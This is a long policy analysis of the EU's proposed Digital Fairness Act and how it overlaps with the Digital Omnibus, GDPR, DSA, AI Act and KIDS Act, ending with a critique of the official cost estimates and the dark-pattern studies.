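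The Omnibus would move most of the cookie rules into the GDPR. Consent would remain the main condition for accessing a user's device, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. But there would be more exceptions, which the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, in *Regulatory Simplification*, calls a "whitelist" of harmless purposes. In the Commission's version, these include security and a website's own visitor statistics. Where a site still needed consent, visitors could refuse with one click, and the site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Eventually browsers would send people's choices automatically, and most sites other than news media would have to respect them.

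This would reduce the number of banners but would not simplify the law in every respect. The ePrivacy Directive would still govern access to non-personal information on a device, so a website's operator would have to work out whether the information was personal to know which law applied.

The DFA would also affect consent banners, although it was not written for them. A banner with a large "accept" button and a refusal option three menus deep could breach both the amended GDPR and the DFA's blacklist.

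More specific EU rules override the UCPD where they conflict with it, and the Commission says the DFA carries over the UCPD's substance. Both laws might still apply to the same banner. In a 2018 case about services that phone companies had activated on SIM cards without telling customers, the Court of Justice held that two laws conflict only if they cannot operate side by side. The DFA and the UCPD can, since a shop that offered a clear one-click refusal would probably satisfy both. The duplication would add little to the cost of designing a banner, but it could expose the shop to two investigations.

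The simplification directive would also amend the ePrivacy Directive, though probably not the part about cookies. In January 2026 the Commission told member states that it could review the remaining ePrivacy rules later (Tar and Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU ePrivacy rules could be revisited after simplification package, commission says*). Those rules include one that lets shops email existing customers about similar products unless those customers object. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (five reasons why the DFA is a wimpish law), complains that the package would still allow businesses to pester their customers with advertising. This suggests that the amendment concerns marketing messages, in which case the directive and the Omnibus would change different parts of the same law.

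Kim van Sparrentak, the Green MEP who will negotiate the DFA for her group, warned Parliament's consumer protection committee on 9 November that a DFA rule on an off switch for addictive features could become "a new cookie banner". According to Stroebele Romero, she fears that people will have to accept or reject a list of addictive features whenever they open a website or app.

The comparison is only partly right. A site may not track visitors until they agree, so it has a reason to interrupt them with a cookie banner. Under Article 17 of the DFA, the addictive features would already be on, so a company would gain nothing by asking. The opt-in that many critics prefer would give companies more reason to show pop-ups, although the ban on nagging would limit them. Van Sparrentak is more convincing on the burden placed on users, who in both cases have to find and change settings that a company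 would rather they left alone.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) also sees a political risk. She argues that companies made cookie consent difficult to navigate, and that the public's frustration then became an argument for weaker privacy law. She expects the same to happen with the off switch, and people to call the weakening "simplification". The Omnibus makes this plausible, since the Commission gives annoyance with cookie banners as one of its main reasons for changing the cookie rules.

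### Profiling and sensitive data

CCIA lists personalised advertising among the subjects that existing law covers. The GDPR does cover it, but generally lets a company use sensitive data, such as health information, if the person explicitly consents. Article 12 of the DFA would ban advertising based on profiling with such data, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog mentions no exception for consent. Without one, a pharmacy that used customers' health data to target advertising with their explicit consent would comply with the GDPR but break the DFA. It could obey both by not using the data, so the laws complement each other.

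The Omnibus would add exceptions to the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data, mainly so that companies can develop and run AI systems when some sensitive data has ended up in their training material. This should not weaken Article 12 of the DFA, which refers to the GDPR's list of sensitive categories, because the exceptions would not change that list. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot about their depression. The Omnibus might make it easier for the chatbot's supplier to keep using a model trained partly on such conversations, but the DFA would still prevent the shop from targeting ads based on what the customer said.

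The Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data is a greater threat to the DFA. Article 12 uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers only personal data. Article 13, on personalised prices, presumably relies on the same definition. If less information counted as personal data, less of what companies do would count as profiling, and both bans would cover less, even if the DFA's text stayed the same.

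An advertising company might know a phone only by a random number. It can see that the phone's owner reads about payday loans late at night, but has no realistic way to identify them. Today a data protection authority would probably treat this record as personal data, because the company can single the owner out. Under the Commission's version of the Omnibus, the company could argue that the record was not personal data for that company. If the argument succeeded, Article 12 would not apply to the ads the company targeted at that phone.

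The choice of definition would affect Article 13 less. A shop that sets prices for customers with accounts knows their names and addresses, so it would still be profiling them under either definition.

The Council's negotiating position would remove this problem by keeping the present definition of personal data, but Parliament has not yet decided. DFA legislators could also protect the act's bans by writing a separate definition of profiling. That would safeguard consumers, with the small complication that "profiling" would mean slightly different things in two EU laws.

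The two proposals do not overlap on most advertising to adults. Meineck points out that companies could still sort people by wealth or by whether they shop compulsively, provided they did not use sensitive data. The GDPR gives consumers some protection against online tracking and the trade in data, but Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance* (a missed opportunity), objects that the DFA leaves them unprotected against both. The Omnibus would loosen the GDPR, and the European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026), argues that the changes go far beyond "targeted modifications". The DFA would not compensate consumers for any protection they lost against ordinary profiling.

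### Chatbots and shopping agents

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Only a few of its rules apply to most shop chatbots. Their suppliers must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That duty took effect in August 2026, and the Commission had not proposed to delay it. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm.

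The AI part of the Omnibus made little difference here because it mainly delays rules on "high-risk" AI, such as systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The Commission proposed moving those deadlines to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the *EU Digital Package Handbook* (2025). The DFA is unlikely to apply before 2029, so the related parts of the AI Act should already apply by the time traders have to follow the DFA's rules on AI.

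The DFA would add a right to reach a human in customer service. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argued before the proposal that existing law already covered human interaction, citing the AI Act and the rules on consumer credit and financial services. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to software, but does not entitle them to reach a human instead. The financial rules do not help customers with other kinds of problems, such as a missing parcel.

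Article 17 would also cover some AI interactions that encourage compulsive use, such as a companion app sending increasingly needy messages whenever its user tries to leave. The AI Act would ban this only if the manipulation was serious enough to threaten significant harm. Article 17 would apply if the company could have foreseen compulsive or excessive use, but its remedy would be much weaker, since the company could keep the feature if it let users turn it off.

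The DFA would regulate shopping agents, an area with few specific rules today. The AI Act regulates companies that develop or use AI systems, but it gives consumers no specific rights against a shop when an agent orders the wrong size or accepts a subscription by mistake. Those cases fall under ordinary contract law, which differs between countries. The DFA's new rights would complement the AI Act, but how well depends on whether legislators make clear who must honour them.

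CCIA objects that several kinds of authority would oversee chatbots and agents. Some cases would involve more than one authority. If a chatbot pretended to be human to sell something, the authority that enforces the AI Act could act against the chatbot's supplier, and the consumer authority could act against the shop. But the supplier and the shop are two companies with separate responsibilities, so this case is a poor example of duplication.

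### Deceptive design and the platform exemptions

Article 10 of the DFA would extend to all traders the ban on deceptive interfaces that Article 25 of the DSA imposes on platforms. It would also be easier to enforce, because a design would only have to be "likely" to deceive or manipulate. But it would protect only consumers, whereas Article 25 also protects businesses, such as a hotel that finds guests through a booking platform.

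Article 25 excludes practices that the UCPD covers, so a platform that sells to consumers does not face the same ban twice. The European Commission proposes that references to the UCPD in other EU laws should count as references to the DFA once the UCPD is no longer in force. Article 25 would then exclude practices covered by the DFA. Since Article 10 of the DFA covers deceptive interfaces in general, Article 25 would add little protection for consumers.

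So Article 10 would mostly replace Article 25, not duplicate it. This could make enforcement easier to challenge. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaches of the DSA, including the deceptive design of its blue checkmark. Under the DFA, a platform fined for similar design could argue that the Commission had used the wrong law. Domínguez de Olazábal also wants legislators to clarify how Article 10 relates to the DSA. A sentence stating which law applies to platforms would probably be enough.

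Article 12 of the DFA already has a clause of this kind, which exempts online platforms, such as marketplaces, that the DSA's equivalent advertising rules cover. CCIA's complaint about duplication is therefore weak on personalised advertising, at least with respect to the DSA.

The DSA's rules on design and advertising do not apply to most platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. If the exemption in Article 12 covers only platforms subject to those rules, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's description suggests, a small marketplace would face the advertising bans for the first time. This would close a gap in protection by giving small businesses duties that EU legislators deliberately spared them in 2022.

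The Brussels think tank CERRE, in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), had recommended a broader solution in which meeting existing rules would count as complying with the DFA wherever it extended those rules to more companies. The Commission has more or less done this for personalised advertising, and influencers could satisfy both laws with one label. The Commission has not provided an equally clear exemption for deceptive design.

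### Addictive design

The Commission has split its proposed rules on addictive design by age. The KIDS Act would ban such design for minors, while the DFA would let adults switch it off. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) presents CCIA's view that the two proposals risk duplicating each other.

McGrath replied to this charge at the November conference. He said the KIDS Act is about the safety, privacy and wellbeing of minors, while the DFA protects the "economic interests of adults and minors". Duball reports that he also said officials had compared the proposals "line by line", and that enforcement would go through the KIDS Act where both laws would protect children.

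His distinction between wellbeing and economic interests is not very convincing for addictive design. An adult who watches videos until three in the morning may not have spent any money, and the harm is mostly to their sleep. The division by age works better, since a video app could implement both the ban and the off switch with the same settings.

If the rules covered only minors, an app would have to know which of its users are minors. Domínguez de Olazábal told netzpolitik.org that this would mean age checks in more places. A single rule for everyone would avoid that, which is one of the better arguments for turning off features such as exercise streaks by default for adults as well. The drawback is that adults who like these features would have to turn them back on.

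The overlap with the DSA is harder to dismiss. The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, including those to physical and mental wellbeing. Less than a week before it proposed the DFA, the Commission criticised TikTok's recommendation system as harmful. Endless scrolling for adults on the largest platforms would come under both the DSA's general duty and the DFA's specific one.

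The laws would have slightly different requirements. After a DSA investigation, the Commission might conclude that an off switch was too weak and press a platform to change the default. The platform could reply that an off switch is sufficient under EU consumer law. Legislators could prevent this argument by stating that compliance with Article 17 does not determine what the DSA requires.

Most other services have no such overlap. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that video games, dating apps, fitness apps and streaming services are largely outside the DSA. Some dating apps may count as platforms because they publish users' profiles, but a typical fitness app does not. If a fitness app used streaks to keep people coming back every day, Article 17 would give its adult users a control that no platform law gives them now.

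### How far the duplication charge holds

In October, before the Commission published its proposal, CCIA argued that existing laws already covered many of the practices the DFA would target. *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns* (Peters, 2026) lists the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive, the DSA, the GDPR and the EU's audiovisual media law. The DFA would repeal the UCPD, however, so it would not duplicate that law.

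CCIA's point is stronger for influencers, who must already disclose advertising under consumer law and sometimes under audiovisual law too. It is weakest for subscriptions, because the Consumer Rights Directive does not require renewal reminders or active acceptance after a free trial.

CCIA is also right that several authorities could investigate similar conduct. EU law limits when they can punish a company twice for the same conduct. In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the Court of Justice allowed two proceedings if clear rules make them predictable, the authorities coordinate, and the combined penalty is proportionate. A company might still have to answer the same questions twice, and pay lawyers to do it, before a court decided whether those conditions were met.

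### Would traders have to collect more data?

CCIA also argues that the DFA would push companies to collect sensitive information. It reads the wider definition of vulnerable consumers in Article 5(3) as including people with addictions or in financial distress, and says that companies may have to monitor their users if they have to foresee such vulnerabilities. Such monitoring would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, under which an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs.

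For personalised advertising and prices, the proposal largely answers the objection. Under Articles 12 and 13, traders do not have to collect extra data, and the rules on minors and vulnerable people apply only if the trader already knows with reasonable certainty that a customer belongs to one of these groups. For example, a shop that has never looked into its customers' finances could not breach Article 13 by failing to notice that one of them was in debt.

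The definition in Article 5(3) also matters for the general ban on unfair practices, where those two clauses do not help. But the duty to foresee vulnerability has existed since 2005, because the UCPD protects vulnerable groups whose reaction a trader "could reasonably be expected to foresee". A lender that advertises to people whom banks have turned down can foresee, without examining anyone's bank account, that many of them are short of money. The new wording, however, refers to personal circumstances, so CCIA has reason to ask whether authorities would start to expect traders to know about individuals. Legislators could settle this by extending the no-extra-data clause to the whole DFA.

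Meineck objects, by contrast, that the certainty requirement leaves some minors and vulnerable people exposed to personalised prices. The clauses that protect privacy also give companies a reason not to find out which customers are vulnerable. To avoid Article 13, a company could stop its software from labelling customers as "in financial distress" but still set prices using signs of distress, such as repeated late-night searches for loans. An authority would then have to prove what the company knew.

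Companies that already profile their customers heavily would have the least reason to object on data minimisation grounds, because they hold the information and the DFA would limit what they do with it. Age checks raise a stronger privacy objection, but the pressure for those comes from the rules for children, including the KIDS Act, and has little to do with the wider definition of vulnerability.

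### A small web shop

The table compares a hypothetical company's main duties today with those it would have if legislators adopted all the Commission's proposals unchanged. The company has eight employees and sells coffee from its own website. It offers a monthly subscription with the first month free, uses cookies for visitor statistics and advertising, and has bought an AI chatbot to answer customers' questions.

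| Subject | Main duties today | After all the proposals | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and advertising claims | National version of the UCPD | DFA, with a longer blacklist | Consumer authority |
| Subscription | Clear information before the order; 14-day right to withdraw, with an online function for using it | The same, plus active acceptance after the free month, a reminder before renewal and a way to cancel online | Consumer authority |
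| Cookie banner | Consent for advertising cookies and usually for visitor statistics | Consent for advertising cookies only; one-click refusal; no new request for six months; respect for browser signals; no manipulative design | Data protection authority, and the consumer authority for design |
| Customer data | Privacy notice; most data breaches reported within 72 hours | Only high-risk breaches reported, within 96 hours | Data protection authority |
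| Personalised ads and prices | Legal basis under the GDPR; notice of automated personalised prices | The same, plus the bans in Articles 12 and 13 | Data protection and consumer authorities |
| Chatbot | Supplier must make sure people know it is AI; shop must not mislead customers through it | The same, plus access to a human and rights for customers who use AI agents | AI and consumer authorities |

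The subscription would cause most of the new work. The company would have to email customers before the free month ended and stop deliveries to anyone who didn't reply. It would probably lose some income from people who had forgotten to cancel. Its website might also need two similar functions, one for withdrawing in the first 14 days and one for cancelling later.

The Omnibus would save the company some work on data protection. If the company gave up advertising cookies, it might be able to remove its cookie banner altogether, because its own visitor statistics would no longer need consent. It would also have to report fewer data breaches. The Omnibus would not make the subscription rules, which come from a different law, any easier to follow.

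The DSA's platform rules would not apply to the shop before or after the changes, because it sells only its own coffee. Customer reviews would not normally make it a platform, since the DSA excludes minor features that depend on another service.

The shop would not gain a new regulator either. It already answers to a consumer authority and a data protection authority, and in principle to the authority that enforces the AI Act, although most AI duties fall on its chatbot supplier. Some countries have a separate regulator for cookies, which would lose most of its role once the cookie rules moved into the GDPR. The Commission would be unlikely to use its new power to fine traders against a local coffee shop. The main change is that a badly designed cookie banner could draw attention from two authorities.

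A company running a large video app would have a much harder time. The Commission could investigate the app's feed under the DSA and its off switch under the revised CPC Regulation. Data protection authorities would oversee its profiling, and other authorities would check its chatbot and its treatment of minors. CCIA calls this an "enforcement maze", which is a fair description for a company of that size.

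## Official estimates of costs and savings

The Commission estimates that the consumer package would save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. The simplification programme counts savings for businesses instead. Comparing the two also requires an estimate of what the package would cost businesses, which is much harder to establish.

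The Commission's impact assessment, listed on the proposal's cover page as SWD(2026) 1100 to 1102, is the place to look for the official estimates. A full comparison of costs and savings needs four figures from it: the one-off cost to businesses, the yearly cost, the share that falls on small firms, and the savings credited to simplification. Xinhua reported the €13.7 billion figure on launch day but gave none of these four, and the calculations below treat them as unknown.

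### What the €13.7 billion counts

Domínguez de Olazábal describes the €13.7 billion as the consumer detriment that the measures could prevent each year, "including the value of time lost". Detriment is the EU's word for harm to consumers. If someone pays for three extra months of a subscription because the website hides the cancellation page, the detriment includes the three payments and the value of the hour spent looking for the page.

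The harm that the package is estimated to prevent exceeds €7.9 billion a year, the Commission's 2024 minimum estimate of the harm to consumers, partly because the new estimate includes time. The 2024 figure covered only financial losses, as the law firm RPC notes in *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*.

Lost time has no market price, so economists have to assign it a value. If 200 million people each lost two hours a year to obstructive websites, the lost time would be worth €4 billion at €10 an hour and €2 billion at €5 an hour, and both rates are defensible.

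Economists usually make an estimate of this kind by multiplying the number of people who encounter a practice by the average loss, and then by the share of that loss the new law would prevent. Surveys can supply the first two numbers, with some error, but the third is a forecast of how traders and consumers would react to rules that do not exist yet. For example, the off switch for addictive features would help only people who used it. Assuming that four in ten users would switch the features off, rather than one in ten, would make the estimated benefit roughly four times as large.

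The forecast also needs a baseline that describes what would happen without the package. The Fitness Check covered 2017 to 2023, according to the European Commission. The DSA has applied to all platforms only since February 2024, and the online withdrawal function only since June 2026. If the Commission based its estimate of harm on the earlier period without adjustment, it would credit the DFA with improvements that other laws were already bringing about.

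The *Joint Statement on Digital Fairness Act* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026), a letter from business groups, made this criticism of the Fitness Check in March 2026. The letter is right about the dates. Whether the error affected the €13.7 billion figure depends on what the Commission did in its impact assessment two years after the Fitness Check. The KIDS Act raises a similar problem, because protecting a child from endless scrolling should count as a benefit of either that law or the Digital Fairness Act, not both.

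### New rules or better enforcement

According to Xinhua, the Commission said the DFA and the revised CPC Regulation could save consumers this amount "together". Xinhua does not report how much each would save, and any split would be partly arbitrary.

Suppose a practice costs consumers €100 million a year. New rules alone would prevent €30 million of that, and better enforcement of the old rules would prevent €20 million. Doing both would prevent €70 million, because authorities can do more with clear rules. An economist would credit enforcement with €40 million of the savings if they counted the rules first, but only €20 million if they counted enforcement first.

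The split matters because the business groups call the CPC revision "a necessary first step" and want it in place before the Commission resorts to a DFA. Their case for waiting would be strong if better enforcement could deliver most of the €13.7 billion without new rules, but weak if it could deliver very little because authorities cannot prove breaches of the old general ban. Assessing that case requires an estimate of what each bill would achieve without the other, which a combined total cannot provide.

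### A bill that differs from the preferred option

The Commission does not have to propose the preferred option in its impact assessment. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog noted that in this case it left out the broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities.

If the €13.7 billion is for the preferred option, it includes harm that the bill would no longer prevent. The cost estimate would then also be too high, because it would include advertisers' costs of complying with a ban that the Commission dropped. The Commission may have recalculated both figures before publication. If it did not, readers could correct the totals only where the assessment gives separate figures for each measure.

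Amendments will widen the gap between the estimate and the law. In a 2016 agreement, Parliament and the Council committed to assessing the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate, but they seldom do. If Parliament turned the off switch into an opt-in, both the benefits and the costs could change a great deal, but people would probably still cite the €13.7 billion estimate.

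### Administrative costs and adjustment costs

The Commission's burden-reduction targets cover administrative costs, which include the costs of providing labels for the public and reports to an authority. The Commission separately counts adjustment costs, which are the costs of changing a product, a service or a way of working to comply with the law.

Administrative costs are fairly easy to estimate. Officials multiply the time a task takes by the hourly cost of labour, the number of times a year a business has to do it, and the number of businesses. If 100,000 traders each spent two hours a year on renewal reminders, at €30 an hour, the cost would be €6 million a year. Officials then subtract the cost of work that businesses would do anyway, such as the reminders some subscription companies already send.

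Adjustment costs depend on what each company has to change. A fitness app might add an off switch for streaks in a week, while a game that earns most of its money from loot boxes might need a new way of making money, so an average of their costs would be a poor estimate for either company.

The table sorts some of the DFA's duties by these definitions. The Commission may have classified a few of them differently.

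| Duty | What the business pays for | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label on influencer advertising | A little time for each post | Administrative |
| Reminder before a contract renews | Setting up and sending a message | Administrative |
| Real-money prices beside virtual ones | Working out and displaying the price | Administrative, with some redesign |
| Off switch for addictive features | Redesigning the app | Adjustment |
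| Access to a human in customer service | Wages | Adjustment, every year |
| Active acceptance after a free trial | Changing the sign-up system | Adjustment, plus lost sales |

The Commission's targets count the cost of information duties but not adjustment costs. The simplification directive would mostly cut information duties, while the DFA's largest costs would be adjustment costs. The package could therefore help the Commission move towards its targets and still leave businesses paying more.

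A games company might save €20,000 a year by no longer repeating the same information with every in-app purchase, but spend €300,000 on rebuilding its shop and adding off switches. Spread over ten years, ignoring interest, the rebuilding costs €30,000 a year, so the company is €10,000 a year worse off. The Commission could still record a saving of €20,000. The labels and reminders would reduce that figure because they are new administrative costs, but they are among the DFA's cheaper duties.

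The distinction also matters for a promise by McGrath. Euronews (2025) reported in April 2025 that he acknowledged EU consumer law costs businesses millions of euros a year, but insisted the new law would lighten their administrative load, particularly for smaller companies. He could prove right about the administrative load even if most small companies' total costs rose.

### Who would pay, and how much

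The Commission's 2024 Fitness Check estimated that complying with the existing consumer directives cost businesses no more than €737 million a year, less than a tenth of the Commission's estimate of the harm to consumers at the time. This figure is a poor guide to the cost of the DFA, because the older directives mostly require traders to give information and deal honestly, while the DFA would make some traders remove features that earn money.

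Small firms usually pay more in proportion to their size, because redesigning a website costs much the same however many people visit it. A €5,000 bill would be 1% of annual sales for a shop that sells €500,000 a year, but only 0.001% for a retailer a thousand times larger. But many small shops rent their website from an e-commerce provider, which could build a cancellation function once for all its customers. An estimate based on every shop hiring its own developer would therefore exaggerate the burden on small firms.

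The deadline also affects costs. Most companies redesign their websites and apps every few years and could include the DFA's requirements in a planned update at little extra cost. With only 12 months to comply, many would have to do the work separately.

The European Commission argued in its call for evidence for the impact assessment that some of these costs would arise without the DFA, because governments were already writing national rules. The estimate therefore depends on a guess about how many governments would soon have passed their own laws on dark patterns. If the Commission assumed that many would have, the DFA would appear to save businesses money, but if it assumed that few would have, the DFA would look expensive.

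The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation that is generally sceptical of regulating technology companies, argues that the Commission consistently underestimates compliance costs. Its example is the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest platforms. The Commission projected that the law would cost these platforms about €21–28 million in total. Even if only the seven companies designated by 2025 shared that amount, each would pay €3–4 million, enough to employ perhaps two dozen engineers for a year. That looks too low for a law that requires Apple to allow rival app stores on its phones.

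One bad forecast does not establish a pattern, and the Digital Markets Act is an unusual law. The organisation also complains that impact assessments overlook indirect costs, which spread from a platform to the advertisers, creators and consumers who use it. This complaint may be more relevant to the DFA. If many adults switched off autoplay, for instance, people who make videos would lose some advertising income, although the loss would come from viewers choosing to watch less.

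Cost estimates can also be too high. According to the Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report*, the Commission sent stakeholders questionnaires about options such as limits on loot boxes and a duty to assess the fairness of interfaces in advance. Companies know best what a redesign would cost them, but they have a reason to overstate the cost of rules they oppose, and officials have few ways to check their figures.

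In a comment on Mondaq, economists drawing on their experience as regulators and advisers call for more economic nuance in the impact assessment. They argue that design choices can reflect legitimate but conflicting needs of consumers and businesses, and give subscription cancellation as an example. A page that offers a discount to a customer who is trying to cancel adds a step, which annoys some customers, while others are glad to pay less. A model that counted every extra click as harm would overstate the benefit of removing the page.

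### The sum with the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus is supposed to save a total of €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, whereas the €13.7 billion is a yearly amount. Spread evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029, the savings would be about €1.7 billion a year. That is probably generous, because the data part is unlikely to become law until well into 2027.

Consumers would then gain about eight times as much each year from the DFA as businesses would save from the Omnibus. But this comparison leaves out what the DFA would cost businesses and how the Omnibus might harm the people whose data it concerns.

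The Omnibus would save businesses €1.7 billion a year. The two programmes together would leave businesses worse off only if the consumer package's costs to them exceeded its savings by more than that amount, which is over twice the Fitness Check's figure for the cost of complying with the existing directives. On compliance spending alone, the DFA would have to be very expensive to cancel out the Omnibus's savings.

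The answer could change if lost sales count as a cost. Consumers now pay part of the €13.7 billion to traders and would keep that money under the DFA. If that part is more than about an eighth of the total, those traders would lose more in sales than all businesses would save from the Omnibus. The Commission could reasonably exclude these losses on the grounds that a company has no right to income from a subscription trap. Consumers would also spend much of the money elsewhere, so other businesses would gain. A single net figure would not show that the companies losing sales because of the DFA would often be different from those saving on paperwork.

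The savings estimate is also weak. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the Omnibus's projected savings the result of an "overly simplistic, one-sided calculation". It doubts that many of the amendments would clarify the law. If they don't, companies would keep paying lawyers to interpret it. The Centre also objects that the Commission proposed substantive changes without properly assessing their effects. The €5 billion estimate excludes the cost of the weaker privacy protection that critics expect from the Omnibus.

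Other official estimates of savings call for similar caution. On the day it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission also proposed a European Business Wallet, a digital identity tool for companies, and suggested that it could save them up to €150 billion a year. That equals the Commission's estimate of the entire administrative burden in the EU. The figures for other bills are often incomplete. In a spring 2026 table of pending proposals, the Council of the EU noted that the benefits of the Industrial Accelerator Act were only partly quantified, and it had no figures for a proposal on geographical indications, which are protected regional product names.

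### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the quality of the Commission's impact assessments and of some of its evaluations, including fitness checks. It judges the analysis, not the merits of the policy. If the Board gives an impact assessment a negative opinion, the department responsible normally has to revise and resubmit it.

In their March 2026 letter, the business groups wrote that the Board had concluded that "the evidence base for the DFA was not sufficiently robust". But the footnoted version, DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026), cites opinion SEC(2024) 245 of 3 October 2024, which concerns the Fitness Check.

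The Board could not have been judging the DFA's impact assessment at that point, because the Commission opened the consultation that fed into the assessment nine months later. The letter's wording is therefore misleading, though the groups have a narrower point. The Commission relies heavily on the Fitness Check to show that there is a problem to solve, so weaknesses in that evidence would also weaken the case for the DFA. The groups only paraphrase the Board, so it is hard to tell how serious those weaknesses were.

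The Commission has since gathered more evidence through the 2025 consultation and the questionnaires, though much of it came from people and companies with a stake in the outcome. The Board's opinion on the DFA's impact assessment should be SEC(2026) 1100, judging by the Commission's usual numbering. That document is also listed on the proposal's cover page. The Commission publishes these opinions only after it adopts a proposal, so the business groups could not have cited this one in their March letter, and the letter does not show whether the Board's verdict on the DFA was favourable.

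The Commission published the Digital Omnibus with a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment, so the Board had no assessment to review. Businesses can fairly demand a high standard of evidence for the DFA, but the estimate that the Omnibus will save them €5 billion has had less scrutiny than the €13.7 billion figure.

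## Studies of consumer harm and the record of enforcement

The business groups that want better enforcement before any new law assume that existing law already bans most of what harms consumers online. Whether they are right is partly a factual question. A harmful design may be lawful, in which case only new rules would help. It may be clearly banned but go unpunished, in which case more inspectors would help. Or the law may ban it only in general terms that no authority has tried to apply, in which case consumers may need both new rules and more inspectors. Most of the research counts harmful designs or adds up losses without separating these cases, so the business groups and the supporters of a new law can cite the same numbers.

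### Counting dark patterns

The European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, published in April 2022, found that 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU used at least one dark pattern, which is now the most quoted figure in the debate. Francisco Lupiáñez-Villanueva, an academic at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) and co-founder of the consultancy Open Evidence, led the study, according to UOC's *A rise in unfair online commercial practices in the European Union*.

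The researchers visited 75 websites and apps as mystery shoppers and recorded what they found. The most common pattern was hidden information or "false hierarchy", in which a trader makes the option it prefers much more prominent than the others, followed by preselected options, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration. A site with one pre-ticked box counted the same as a site with ten dark patterns, so the 97% shows how few popular sites avoided them altogether but does not measure how bad the practices were on the rest.

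The same study included an online experiment with more than 7,000 people in six countries. Dark patterns made participants more likely to make choices that conflicted with their stated preferences. About 51% of vulnerable participants did so, against 47% of average participants. The small gap suggests that these designs are not mainly a problem for vulnerable people.

National consumer authorities produced a much lower figure the same year. In a coordinated sweep, they checked 399 online shops for three dark patterns and found at least one in about 40% of them. They found fake countdown timers in 42 shops, false hierarchy in 54 and hidden information in 70. The European Commission (2023) also reported that 23 shops hid information to manoeuvre people into a subscription, and that 27 of the 102 shopping apps in the sweep had at least one of the three patterns.

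Much of the gap between 97% and 40% could arise because the mystery shoppers looked for about 18 kinds of dark pattern and the authorities looked for three. If every site had an 18% chance of using any given pattern, independently of the others, its chance of using at least one of 18 would be 1 − 0.82¹⁸, or about 97%, and its chance of using at least one of three would be 1 − 0.82³, or about 45%. Real patterns are not independent or equally common, and popular sites may behave differently from ordinary shops. Still, the two results are compatible, and a study that checks for more patterns will nearly always report a higher percentage.

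Both figures are now dated, because the researchers and the authorities did their work before the DSA's ban on deceptive design began to apply to all platforms in February 2024. People still use them, however. For example, BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), published shortly before the DFA proposal, cites the 97% figure.

### The Fitness Check

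In its broader 2024 Fitness Check, the Commission assessed whether the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and a 1993 directive on unfair contract terms still protected consumers online between 2017 and 2023. Officials used a consumer survey, a public consultation and an external study. They also drew on the 2022 behavioural study (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission's findings on the digital fairness fitness check*), so the Fitness Check does not independently confirm the 97% figure.

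The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check* (2024) calls the directives' objectives "highly relevant" but rates their effectiveness as "limited". The Commission estimates that consumers lose €7.9 billion a year, or about €18 per resident, with the highest losses among younger people. Only 10–18% of traders reported high compliance costs, depending on the task.

The €7.9 billion covers losses from problems that consumers experienced online, whether or not the trader broke the law. It would be an argument for more inspectors if most of it came from practices that are already illegal, and for the DFA if most of it came from lawful ones. The Commission warned that it was hard to separate the directives' effects from other influences, and online effects from offline ones. Its newer estimate of €13.7 billion also does not separate legal practices from illegal ones.

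The survey evidence is weaker. The European Commission reports that 37% of people in the consumer survey had the impression that a company knew about their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. Few people can see what a company knows about them, so the true share could be higher or lower. The law firm Freshfields cites the public consultation, in which 89% of consumers said that dark patterns had confused them and 76% said they had felt pressure to buy. But those respondents chose to take part, and people with a grievance are more likely to do that.

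In the Fitness Check, the European Commission found gaps in legal protection, uncertainty about what the rules mean, diverging national laws, and too little enforcement by both authorities and private claimants. The opening summary of the Fitness Check in the DFA's explanatory memorandum mentions "gaps and legal uncertainties" but not weak enforcement, which the Commission addresses in the separate CPC revision. Someone who read only the DFA proposal could easily conclude that the Commission had blamed the rules more than the authorities.

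Many of these gaps are also problems of clarity. The Commission complains that the directives' broad wording is "not specific enough" for anyone to apply it effectively to an interface. In its 2024 press release, reproduced in EOC's *Commission evaluation shows the benefits and limitations of online consumer protection laws*, it conceded that some of the practices may already be illegal.

### The retailers' study

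*Digital Fairness in Online Retail* (Kühling and Sauerborn, 2024) concludes that current law covers most dark patterns and needs only minor adjustments. The study was finished a month before the Commission published the Fitness Check, which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Three retail associations, Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe, commissioned it from Jürgen Kühling, a law professor in Regensburg, and Cornelius Sauerborn, a lawyer in Munich.

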